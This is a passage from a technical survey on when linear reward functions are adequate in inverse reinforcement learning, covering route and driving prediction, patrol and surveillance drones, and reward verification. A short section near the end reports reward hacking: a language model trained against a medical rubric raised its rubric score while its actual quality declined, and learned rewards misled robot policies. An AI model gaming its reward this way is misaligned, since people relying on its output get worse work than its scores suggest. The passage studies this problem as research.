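Better teaching couldn't fix the problem, because it came from the form of the reward. One teacher picked demonstrations at random. The other regularly tested the learner and chose the demonstration where the learner's behaviour differed most from the teacher's in total reward. With the linear learner, the second teacher kept returning to the carpool lane and police, where the learner was still doing badly. The learner spent its lessons on something it couldn't represent, so it ended up worse overall than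 with random demonstrations.

Kamalaruban and colleagues then gave the learner a reward with a squared term,

r = w·φ + (v·φ)²,

where w and v are two lists of weights. The squared term can represent the reversal because squaring a sum creates products. Let H be 1 in the carpool lane and P be 1 when police are present, and suppose that the reward for both together is −5. Then

r = −8H − P + (3H − P)²

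gives +1 for the carpool lane alone, 0 for police alone and −8 − 1 + 4 = −5 for both. With this form, the learner did acquire the preference, and it learned much faster from the adaptive teacher than from random demonstrations.

A single squared term can't represent every set of interactions. The product of features i and j has the weight 2vᵢvⱼ, so any two features with non-zero entries in v must interact. If carpool lanes interact with police, and cars interact with grass, the term also forces carpool lanes to interact with cars. This restriction did no harm here because the task contained only one important interaction.

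### Which route will a taxi take?

The true reward behind recorded driving is unknown, so researchers judge a learned reward by how well it predicts what people do. Choi and Kim did this with 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, on a map with 20,531 road segments. The trips averaged 2.27 miles. The features were each segment's road type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. The table shows the percentage of turns each method predicted correctly and the share of the distance for which it predicted the right road.

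| Method | Turns | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set from how often each feature occurs | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL (linear) | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL (linear) | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Choi and Kim's composite features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Composite features improved route prediction by 1.8 percentage points over the better linear method. The two linear methods differed by 4.1 points, although they used the same features. The method of fitting the weights therefore mattered more than the ability to represent interactions. A simple count of feature visits did slightly better than maximum entropy IRL. The standard errors for the two best route scores were 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the gain from composite features is uncertain.

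The learned reward contained a plausible interaction. It gave hard left turns the largest penalty, −2.40, on any road. It also had a composite feature with a weight of −1.98 that applied to most highway turns but not to soft right turns, which drivers use to reach an exit.

In the learned reward, whether a highway scores higher or lower than a secondary street can depend on whether the roads are one-way. For a taxi driving straight ahead, a highway scores 0.27 points lower than a secondary street with the same speed limit and number of lanes if both roads are one-way, but 0.14 points higher if both are two-way. The order reverses because another composite feature subtracts 0.41 points on two-way roads that aren't highways. This probably affects few real trips, since maps usually show the two carriageways of a highway as separate one-way roads.

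### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) compared reward functions on far more data. The dataset had about 110 million training routes and 10 million validation routes, all from people using navigation. The features of each road segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole route. The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas, and all four learned rewards in it were learned with the paper's own IRL algorithm.

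| Reward | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned weighted sum | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One learned weight per road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and segment weights | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads helped predict car routes but slightly reduced accuracy for mopeds and scooters. Learning the weights of a linear reward from data improved accuracy for all three vehicle types, and it helped with cars more than the hand-tuned penalties did.

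Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network added only 0.7 points for cars and 0.6 for mopeds and scooters. Barnes and colleagues also tried both forms with three older IRL algorithms, and the network's advantage for cars ranged from 0 to 0.9 points. The network helped more with the loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the routes people took, reducing it from 3.93 to 3.59. So the non-linear reward gave better probabilities but rarely changed which route ranked first.

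The biggest gain came from giving each road segment its own weight. This reward is linear in a very long list of indicator features, one for each segment. Part of its advantage came from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The learned weight cancelled the mistaken penalty. Such a weight doesn't capture an interaction between features or a general preference, and it can't help on a road that was missing from the training data.

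Linearity also made it easier to simplify the map. Barnes and colleagues merged consecutive segments where a driver had no choice of turn, and added up their features. With a linear reward, the merged segment has the same total reward as the originals. With a neural network, the total can change, because the output for the summed features may differ from the sum of the outputs for each segment. However, accuracy barely changed when they tested this compression.

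The small gain from the network is evidence that a weighted sum captures most of what these features can predict about route choice. Drivers' preferences could still be complex, because scenery and safety can also affect the choice of route, and a network can't learn how missing features like these interact with the others.

### Predicting cars on a highway

Steering through traffic involves different decisions from choosing a route. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fits linear rewards to the driving of cars recorded on a 640-metre section of US Highway 101. It assumes that a driver imagines several possible trajectories for the next five seconds and chooses among them as in the maximum entropy model. For each situation, the method generates about 30 candidate trajectories, which differ in final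 speed and in whether the car changes lane.

The reward had eight features: speed, three measures of comfort, the risk from the vehicles in front and behind, collisions, and the braking that the manoeuvre would force on other drivers. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 and learned the others. They fitted a separate set of weights to each driver and a single set to a sample of 20 drivers. They then tested both approaches on 100 vehicles, measuring error as the distance between the predicted and actual positions after five seconds.

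| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear reward, separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| Linear reward, shared weights | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-changing rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The vehicles took 50 to 70 seconds to cover the 640 metres, so they travelled roughly 45 to 65 metres in five seconds. An error of 2 or 3 metres is small by comparison. However, the test favoured the linear rewards because it counted the best of their three most probable trajectories, while the other two models each made only one prediction.

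The advantage of personal weights is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second clips from each vehicle's trip and randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing. Fifty clips add up to 250 seconds, so clips from a trip of at most 70 seconds must overlap. The clips used to train a personal reward could therefore include much of a test clip.

The choice of features mattered about as much as using personal weights. When Huang and colleagues removed the feature for braking by other drivers, the error of the shared reward rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, an increase larger than the difference in error between shared and personal weights.

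*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, a 2026 paper on small vehicles that travel in pairs, found that constant weights predicted drivers' choices better than chance. The learned weights reached a log-likelihood of −3.35, compared with −3.79 for equal weights and −4.77 for random choice. If these are averages per choice, the model typically gave the driver's actual choice a probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for random choice. The drivers were nearly always moving at cruising speed, so a quarter of the training samples were deliberately drawn from speeds below 0.6 metres per second, because the data would otherwise have provided no evidence about how the reward should treat standing still.

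These two tests show that linear rewards can make useful predictions, but neither compares them with a more flexible reward. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) starts with a flexible reward. It uses adversarial IRL to learn human driving behaviour, on the grounds that defining the reward by hand is slow and tedious. That is a good reason to learn a reward from data, but it applies equally to learning the weights of a linear reward.

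### Interactions hidden in the features

Huang and colleagues' reward is linear in its features, but some of those features already combine several measurements. The risk from the vehicle in front is

exp(−gap/speed),

where gap/speed is the time the car would need to reach the other vehicle's current position. The same gap is therefore riskier at a higher speed.

| Gap | Risk at 10 m/s | Risk at 20 m/s | Increase |
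|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 20 m | 0.135 | 0.368 | 0.233 |

Suppose each metre per second of speed is worth 0.01 points and the risk feature has a weight of −1. Speeding up from 10 to 20 m/s then earns 0.10 points before subtracting the added risk. The total reward rises by about 0.05 if the gap is 60 metres but falls by about 0.13 if the gap is 20 metres. Speeding up can therefore raise or lower the reward depending on the gap, even though the reward is a weighted sum with fixed weights.

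The designer built in this interaction by putting gap and speed into one formula. The learner only has to find the two weights, whose ratio determines the gap at which speeding up becomes undesirable.

The feature for braking by other drivers is even more complex. Huang and colleagues calculate it by simulating how the surrounding vehicles would respond to each candidate trajectory and adding up their predicted decelerations. Its value depends on the positions and speeds of several vehicles at once, so it can contain many interactions among them before the learner gives it a single weight.

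This helps explain why linear rewards do well on recorded traffic and badly in the police task. In the police task, the learner had to discover the interaction from separate features. On Highway 101, the designers already knew that a short gap is more dangerous at high speed. Hand-shaped features work well for interactions that designers expect, but not for ones they overlook. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their features can't fully represent human driving, and that a linear reward with constant weights may not hold in real-world conditions. They suggest a neural network as a next step.

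### Weights that change with the traffic

Planning software for automated cars often uses a linear reward that experts tune by hand. *Driving with Style* (2019) replaced the hand-tuned weights with weights learned from human driving and reported better results. It also learned separate linear rewards for different driving environments, because one set of weights didn't suit them all.

*Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why the weights need to change. Keeping to the centre of the lane matters on a straight road, but drivers allow themselves more deviation in a curve. A fixed weight on distance from the centre is therefore too low for the straight road, too high for the curve, or both.

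One solution is to sort driving situations into groups and learn a linear reward for each group. The learner can do this without labels by alternately estimating how likely each demonstration is to belong to each group and refitting each group's weights. But the number of groups limits how finely the reward can adapt, and the car has to work out while driving which group applies.

Rosbach and colleagues used a neural network to predict the weights directly. In each planning cycle, the planner generates a large set of possible manoeuvres and chooses one. The network receives the features and actions of all the manoeuvres from one cycle and outputs the weights for the next. The weights stay fixed within a cycle, so the planner can still score each manoeuvre with a weighted sum.

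The network, trained by backpropagation using the maximum entropy gradient, outperformed the grouped rewards. It performed about as well as linear rewards that received advance information about the situation.

The second comparison suggests that a linear reward can be adequate within a known situation, and that the network's main contribution is to recognise the situation. But the lane-centre example only requires a feature to become less important, so it doesn't test whether the network can learn a reversal like the one in the police task. The predicted weights also depend on the previous planning cycle, so they could lag behind a sudden change.

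Location can also serve as a context. Barnes and colleagues divided the world's road network into regions and learned a separate reward for each. Accuracy fell when they applied one region's reward to another region, which they took as evidence of local preferences. Because they learned each reward separately, data from one region could not improve the reward for another.

Behaviour can also change with the situation even when a person's preferences stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people whose planning depth varies from state to state. One of its datasets comes from 47 people who played a driving game on a three-lane highway. The model allows planning depths from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A driver who brakes early in dense traffic might care more about collisions there, or might be looking further ahead. A learner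 that assumes a constant planning depth could mistake the effect of looking further ahead for a change in the reward weights.

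## What happens in surveillance and patrol?

Surveillance uses reward learning in two ways. An operator can teach a patrol or search machine what is worth inspecting. The machine then acts on the learned reward, so a wrong weight sends it to the wrong place. Alternatively, an observer can watch someone else's guard, drone or satellite and infer its reward function, mainly to predict what it will do next. This observer can't ask anyone questions. In both cases, nearly all the published systems described here use a weighted sum of features.

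### One weight for two situations

Suppose a security company flies the same drone over a closed warehouse yard at night and a public fair by day. Someone in the yard may be an intruder, so a spot there is more worth inspecting if a person is present. At the fair, people are expected and a drone hovering over them is a nuisance, so the company would rather inspect an unattended back gate. The table gives the value of inspecting one spot.

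| | Fair by day (n = 0) | Closed yard at night (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present (x = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| People present (x = 1) | −2 | +5 |

The presence of people lowers the value by 3 at the fair and raises it by 4 in the yard. The difference between these two effects, the interaction contrast, is 7, and the reward is 1 − 3x + 7xn.

Now suppose the drone has enough battery to inspect one of two spots, an empty one and one with people. If "people present" has a positive weight, the drone goes to the people at both the yard and the fair. This is right in the yard, but at the fair it earns −2 instead of 1. With a negative weight, the drone always goes to the empty spot. This is right at the fair, but in the yard it inspects an empty corner instead of the person at the loading dock, and earns 1 instead of 5. Giving night-time its own weight doesn't help, because that adds the same amount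 to the reward for both spots in the yard.

As in objectworld, the fitted weight depends on the mix of situations in the data. It is +0.5 if the yard and the fair supply equal numbers of examples and people are equally common in both. In the yard, that weight has the right sign but is too small. The drone won't take a detour with a 1-point penalty to inspect a person there, although inspecting the person is worth 4 points more than inspecting an empty spot.

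The company could fix the reward by adding the product xn as a feature, but it would have to decide what n means. The yard is both dark and closed, and the fair is both light and open, so the data can't show whether people are worth inspecting because it is dark or because the place is closed. A drone that learned to inspect people at night would hover over the crowd at an evening concert.

### Teaching a search drone

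*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) presents RINAO, a system that lets rescue workers tell a search drone which parts of a map matter. The researchers tested it with 10 public-safety experts, who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. All worked on the same scenario, a search for a missing backpacker across about 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness.

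RINAO divides the map into cells and gives each cell g the reward

r_g = θ·Φ_g + Δ·Ψ_g.

Φ_g records how close the cell is to roads, trails, structures, water bodies, tree canopy, and streams and other channels. Ψ_g holds features that the user adds by drawing an area and attaching an instruction, such as "Go west of the field". The lists θ and Δ contain the weights.

The model learns the weights from the user, who marks points to visit or avoid and can give some features priority. The probability of a "visit" mark rises with the cell's reward along an S-shaped curve, and the model includes a 10% chance that the user meant the opposite. Before the user marks any points, the expected weight is 0 for map features, 1.5 for features the user added and 6 for priorities.

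The model has no interactions between map features, so a nearby trail adds the same amount beside a lake as in a forest. The user can raise the value of a whole valley but can't change how much trails matter inside it. The user can work around this by drawing a tight outline around the important trails, which in effect builds the interaction by hand.

RINAO can adapt to a new context between missions because it infers new weights each time and doesn't carry over old preferences. The scenario shows why this is useful. The missing man had recently been through a break-up, which suggested a possible mental health crisis and was a reason to look more closely at cliffs. Snow and high winds also made it more likely that he had sheltered somewhere protected from the west. For the security company, the fair and the yard could be two missions with opposite weights on people, but new weights wouldn't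 help if one flight covered both.

Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with Abbeel and Ng's method, which received the same features but learned from flight paths that the experts drew. Higher scores are better in every row except the last.

| Measure | RINAO | Abbeel and Ng's method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with features the expert listed freely | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Match with the expert's ranking of given features | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
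| Agreement on which of two paths is better | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Learned reward of the expert's path, relative to the planner's | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Error in rating 21 locations | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

The largest relative difference is in the location ratings, but the rating formula divides each squared error by the method's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a less certain method can score better without being more accurate. RINAO more clearly reduced the effort required, taking 1.7 seconds on average instead of 14.0 and needing 1.6% as many points on the map.

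Both methods fitted a weighted sum, so it is unclear whether linearity caused their low scores for matching the experts' own lists. The scores were low partly because some experts misunderstood the question and many named features that the system lacked, most often peaks and ridges.

### Watching a guard through gaps

Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi studied the second use with a robot that must cross hallways patrolled by two guards. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the robot sees only parts of the guards' routes. It infers each guard's reward, calculates the resulting policy, and predicts the guards' movements to plan its crossing. The version in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses six yes/no features to describe the guards' actions, and each guard can see three squares ahead.

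*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* (Bogert, 2016) found that the robot's success rate rose almost linearly with how accurately it had learned the guards' behaviour. The guards changed their behaviour when they met in a narrow hallway, where one might stop while the other edged past. Bogert modelled these encounters as a separate game, so the weighted sum didn't have to capture the effect of one guard's presence on the other.

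Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, simulated a drone that tracks a fugitive across a grid of 12 sectors, some under forest. The fugitive's reward is a weighted sum of three yes/no features: making a move, reaching the safe sector and reaching a penalty sector. A simple learner leaves steps hidden by the trees out of its feature counts, so it has no evidence for the weight of a feature that occurs only there.

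The method alternates two steps. It uses the current weights to estimate what the fugitive did out of sight, then refits the weights to the completed feature counts. For example, if the current weights give a 20% chance that the hidden route crossed the penalty sector, the method counts 0.2 visits. When the same sectors were hidden in every run, its error eventually reached zero, while the simple learner's stayed well above zero. The method also worked when the hidden sectors changed from run to run. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) reports a later method that is faster and more accurate.

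Filling in the hidden steps could conceal a reversal. If the visible steps carry no information about a hidden choice, the estimated counts are what the current weights predict, and refitting leaves those weights unchanged. A linear learner therefore fills the hidden steps with the behaviour of an agent with a linear reward, so those steps can't provide evidence against a linear reward. The fugitive experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated fugitive had a linear reward over the three features.

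A second experiment in the same paper shows how a designer can build in an interaction between features. A robot arm learned to sort soft and hard balls from a person whose grip strength it couldn't observe. Only the soft balls needed a gentle grip, so Bogert and colleagues gave each type of ball its own "handle gently" feature. With their method, the arm damaged none of the 24 balls, while with the simple learner it damaged 11. The security company could likewise use separate features for people in closed yards and people at fairs.

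### Listening to a patrol drone

In one simulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), a drone guards a corridor while a hidden robot has to observe it by the sound of its propellers. The drone can fly forward, turn around or hover. Its reward is a weighted sum of yes/no features for moving forward and for making a U-turn in a given state.

The drone's sound becomes four times as intense when its distance from the robot halves. From one reading, the robot can tell how far away the drone is but not which way it is flying, so it fits a curve to the intensity over each time step. It then considers all the flights that could have produced the sound, weighted by their probability. Under heavy noise, this led to smaller errors than picking the most likely position and action at each step.

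Shahryari and Doshi also ran a physical test with two ground robots, in which the intruder had a camera and range sensor as well as a microphone. The intruder reached its goal unseen in 7 of 10 runs with the full method, 4 of 10 with the most likely steps, and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. The difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

### Inferring what a drone or satellite is for

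A flight controller can steer a drone by minimizing a running cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped. Perrusquía and Guo (2023), in *Drone's Objective Inference using Policy Error Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer this cost from the drone's movements, using a weighted sum of polynomial features. In one simulation, e₁ is the drone's height above its target and e₂ is the rate at which e₁ changes. The cost, apart from a charge for thrust, is

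100e₁² + 100e₁e₂ + 100e₂².

Because of the product term, the same climb can lower or raise the cost, depending on whether the drone is below or above the target. Climbing at 0.5 metres per second lowers the cost from 100 to 75 when the drone is 1 metre below a stationary target, but raises it from 100 to 175 when the drone is 1 metre above.

However, this interaction can't be inferred from the drone's behaviour. Two rival methods recovered the weights of the squared terms almost exactly, but gave the product weights of about 206 and 213 instead of 100. This is because 100e₁e₂ is the rate of change of 50e₁², so over any flight that ends on target, it adds up to −50 times the square of the starting error. Changing the product's weight therefore changes the total cost but not the best way to fly.

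Perrusquía and Guo recovered the correct weight because their method also received measured values of the cost. Someone watching an unknown drone wouldn't normally have those values.

Linares and Furfaro (2017), in *Space Objects Maneuvering Detection and Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a satellite that earned rewards for staying near its assigned position and for visiting two other spots, one at the lower left of the map and one at the upper right. Moving right can therefore take the satellite away from a reward in the lower half of the map and towards one in the upper half.

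The learned reward was a weighted sum of 25 radial basis functions. Each function peaks at one point of a five-by-five grid and fades with distance. Each depends on both coordinates at once, so the sum can represent an interaction between them. Even with perfect measurements, the learned reward contained the lower-left peak but missed the upper-right one. The functions can represent both peaks, so the demonstrations or the learning method, which was Abbeel and Ng's, are a more likely cause than the features.

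Doerr, Linares and Furfaro (2019), in *Space Objects Maneuvering Prediction via Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used quadratic costs. They called Gaussian processes and neural networks "unnecessary" because they had given their simulated satellites a quadratic reward. This reasoning holds in the simulation, but a real operator's reward function may not be quadratic.

### The missing comparison

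| Study | Features in the weighted sum | What the experiments compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Map features and user-drawn areas | Learning from marked points and from flight paths |
| Bogert and colleagues | Yes/no features | Ways to handle hidden steps |
| Shahryari and Doshi | Yes/no features of movement | Ways to handle noisy sound |
| Perrusquía and Guo | Squares and products of errors | Three algorithms that all fit squares and products |
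| Linares and Furfaro | 25 radial basis functions | The learned reward and the true one |

None of these experiments compared a linear reward with a non-linear one on the same features. The simulated fugitive and drones also had rewards of the form the learner assumed, so the tests couldn't show what happens when the learner assumes the wrong form.

The algebra proves that no single weight on "people present" works in both places in the patrol example. The claim that a non-linear learner would do better in practice is an inference from experiments on objectworld and simulated highways. These experiments also provide no estimate of how often real patrol preferences reverse.

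### Why a reversal may go unnoticed

Reversals may be harder to detect in surveillance than in driving because the decisive events can be rare and the drone's response can be hidden, although none of these studies measured the difficulty. If someone enters the closed yard on 2% of nights, there is a 55% chance that 30 nights of demonstrations include no intruder. It takes 149 nights to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If walls or trees hide the drone's response 60% of the time, it takes 373 nights to have the same chance of seeing the drone respond to an intruder.

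An observer can also see or hear a response without knowing its cause. Suppose a guard drone turns back whenever it detects a person. A robot that hears only the propellers can detect the U-turns but not the people who cause them, so the turns look like random variation or a general preference for U-turns.

Operators may also provide too little data to estimate interactions. One expert in the RINAO study marked 190 points, but another marked only six. A linear reward over the six map features needs six weights, and including their 15 possible pairs would add 15 more. But an operator can answer a direct question about people in a closed yard before any intruder appears, whereas someone watching another party's drone has to wait for one.

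## When is a linear reward good enough, and how can one tell?

A linear reward is often good enough when each feature always helps or always harms, even if the size of its effect varies. It fails when a feature's effect changes direction. Designers can look for these reversals by asking people a few targeted questions and by testing the learned reward in environments the learner hasn't seen.

### Why rough weights predict well

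The main evidence for weighted sums comes from psychology and is older than IRL. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared weighted sums with human judges. One task was to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' ratings. A regression on exam scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college reached .38 on students left out of the fitting. Equal weights on the same three measures, after putting them on a common scale, reached .48.

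Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several such tasks in 1974. They also tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only the signs in advance. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Human judges | Random weights, correct signs | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
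| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | – |

Regression beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were 861 patients and 11 weights to estimate. For the Illinois grades, there were 90 students and 10 weights.

Rough weights do well because different weighted sums of the same features tend to rank cases similarly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, 2X + Y has a correlation of .80 with X + 2Y, even though the weights are swapped. A wrong sign does far more damage, since the correlation between 2X + Y and −2X + Y is −.60.

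Dawes says linear models work well when the features are conditionally monotone, meaning that one can scale each feature so that higher values predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others. A preference for driving at 50 km/h meets this condition if the designer measures closeness to 50. The driver who speeds only when police are absent violates it, because whether a higher speed is better depends on whether police are present.

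Interactions alone don't violate the condition. In the ellipse task, the experimenters gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its size, eccentricity and greyness. The formula contains only products, yet equal weights reached .97. The effect of i is j + k, which is always positive if j and k are. For three independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, this formula's correlation with a plain sum is .96. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the effects can change sign and the correlation is exactly zero.

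Measurement error can also favour a weighted sum. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, considered an outcome that is 1 only when two variables both exceed a threshold. With perfect measurements, the boundary between 0 and 1 has a sharp corner. As the measurements get noisier, the best boundary flattens towards a straight line, which a weighted sum can represent.

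The designer still has to choose the features and know whether each one should raise or lower the reward. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did.

### From prediction to choice

Dawes measured correlations, whereas an agent picks the option with the highest reward. A weighted sum can correlate well with the true reward and still fail to identify the best option, as the driver's preferences show. If the four combinations of speed and police are equally common, the best weighted sum gives police a weight of −1 and speed a weight of 0. Its correlation with the true reward is .71, higher than for any prediction about students or patients in the table, but it gives the agent no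 guidance on how fast to drive because it assigns both speeds the same reward.

The exact weights matter more when features trade off against each other. Dawes notes that weighted sums resemble one another as long as the features aren't negatively correlated. The routes left for a planner to choose between often have negatively correlated features, because it has already discarded the routes that are worse in every respect. The correlation between 2X + Y and X + 2Y is 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, 0.50 when their correlation is −0.5, and zero when it is −0.8.

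An interaction without a reversal does limited harm. Suppose the courtyard robot always uses a grass weight of −2.5, halfway between the true values for dry and waterlogged grass. It makes a mistake only if avoiding a grass step lowers the rest of its reward by between 1 and 2.5 points on a dry day, or between 2.5 and 4 on a wet one, and it never loses more than 1.5 points per step by making that mistake. When avoiding the grass doesn't lower the rest of its reward, the robot chooses correctly in any weather.

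With a reversal, the agent gets even that easy choice wrong in one of the settings, as the patrol drone did.

### The price of extra terms

A linear reward over 20 features has 20 weights. Adding a product for every pair of features adds 190 weights, and adding one for every group of three adds another 1,140. Dawes says that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before its weights outperform equal ones on new cases. By that rule, the linear reward needs 300 to 400 observations, and a reward that includes the pairs needs 3,150 to 4,200. If each observation is an answer that takes a person ten seconds, the linear reward takes about an hour of answering and the one with pairs takes 9 to 12 hours.

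The rule is only a rough guide for reward learning, because it concerns numerical outcomes and a choice between two options carries less information than a number does. But a learner that expects most interactions to be zero can manage with less data. Still, the studies of driving and mini-golf collected only 100 and 15 training answers per person, respectively, far too few to estimate 190 unrestricted interactions.

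A designer who suspects one particular interaction has a much easier problem. Suppose people rate the four combinations of two yes/no features equally often, with independent errors of variance σ². If the interaction contrast is I, leaving out the product term puts every fitted reward off by I/4, which is a squared error of I²/16. Estimating the term from n ratings adds an average squared error of σ²/n. The term therefore improves accuracy when

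n > 16σ²/I².

If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the grass contrast of −3 justifies a product term after 8 ratings, while a contrast of 0.5 justifies one only after more than 256 ratings.

### When a flexible reward learns the wrong thing

More data doesn't always fix the problems of a flexible reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network rewards with two hidden layers for three simulated robot tasks. To produce the training data, they generated 324 trajectories of varying quality and used the true reward to label the better one in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

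| Task | Test preferences predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the successful policy. The reward was therefore at fault, and better policy training wouldn't have fixed the problem.

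In most of the feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions predicted the labels almost as well as the distance between them. The network learned to reward movement in one direction, and the policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Movement in that direction should increase the reward until the spoon reaches the mouth and decrease it afterward. The network was flexible enough to represent this reversal, but few training examples included positions beyond the mouth.

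The reaching task failed because of joint speed, a feature that was not part of the true reward. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the arm learned to spin far faster than it had in any training trajectory. Removing such irrelevant features greatly improved performance.

Tien and colleagues also compared a larger network with a smaller one, using a measure of distance between rewards that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it on the states that the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598). So a designer who judged the networks on data like the training data would have picked the larger one, even though it was worse on the states that mattered.

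These results don't show that a linear reward is safer, because Tien and colleagues didn't test one. Given only the signed difference, a linear reward couldn't represent the feeding preference. Flexible rewards can also work well. In a running task where the true reward depended mainly on forward speed, the network's reward broadly agreed with the true one once it had enough data. In the scratching task, where more data and larger networks hadn't helped, performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a feature recording whether the robot had completed a scratch. A well-chosen combination of measurements can therefore help a network as much as it helps a linear reward.

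*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reliance on spurious correlations "reward confusion". Recent work on language models finds a similar gap between the learned score and actual quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions against a rubric, a list of grading criteria. Its rubric score kept rising to 72%, but its score on a separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern with learned reward models, and an explicit list of criteria doesn't prevent it either.

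Average accuracy can hide the errors that cause these failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model can predict held-out preferences well and still fail systematically on one group of prompts. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a visual reward model for robots had hidden errors in exactly the cases that policy training amplified. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), combining several reward models can substantially reduce the problem, and retraining the reward model as the policy changes helps under some conditions.

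### Inspecting and verifying a reward

A person can check every weight in a linear reward against their own judgement. A neural network can't be checked this way, but Tien and colleagues plotted how its output changed with each input at each step of a trajectory, which revealed the mistake in the feeding task. However, each plot covers only the states on that trajectory, whereas a weight in a linear reward has the same effect in every state. Checking the weights of a linear reward can also miss problems, because a weight that looks sensible can be the average of two opposite effects.

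Linearity also lets a tester verify a robot's alignment with few questions. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines a robot as aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward. The paper's exact tests assume that the robot maximizes a weighted sum of k features and that the tester knows those features. The tester can then recover all the weights by asking for the robot's reward in at most k suitably chosen states.

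In the courtyard, two questions are enough: what is the dock worth, and what is a lawn square worth? The owner wants the robot to take the paved route, which it prefers if

−0.139·w(dock) − 1.71·w(lawn) > 0.

The two numbers are the differences in discounted feature totals between the paved route and the lawn route. A robot that answers 10 and −3 passes with a score of 3.74, and one that answers 10 and −0.5 fails with −0.53. The tester can reuse this inequality to test any robot with a reward of this form, without calculating the robot's policy.

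The same answers can verify the robot in a second environment. After the gardener closes part of the path, the owner wants the robot to cross the lawn, which requires

0.251·w(dock) + 1.71·w(lawn) > 0.

The robot with weights 10 and −3 now fails. With the dock worth 10, a robot passes both tests only if its lawn weight is between −1.47 and −0.81.

If the robot can't report its rewards, the tester can ask it to choose between trajectories. In a small gridworld, Brown and colleagues needed only two such questions to verify any robot that met their assumptions. In a driving simulator, they built tests from the preferences of a simulated person, and one test with six questions classified every reward correctly. Tests built from more than 50 preferences were little better than those built from 50. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

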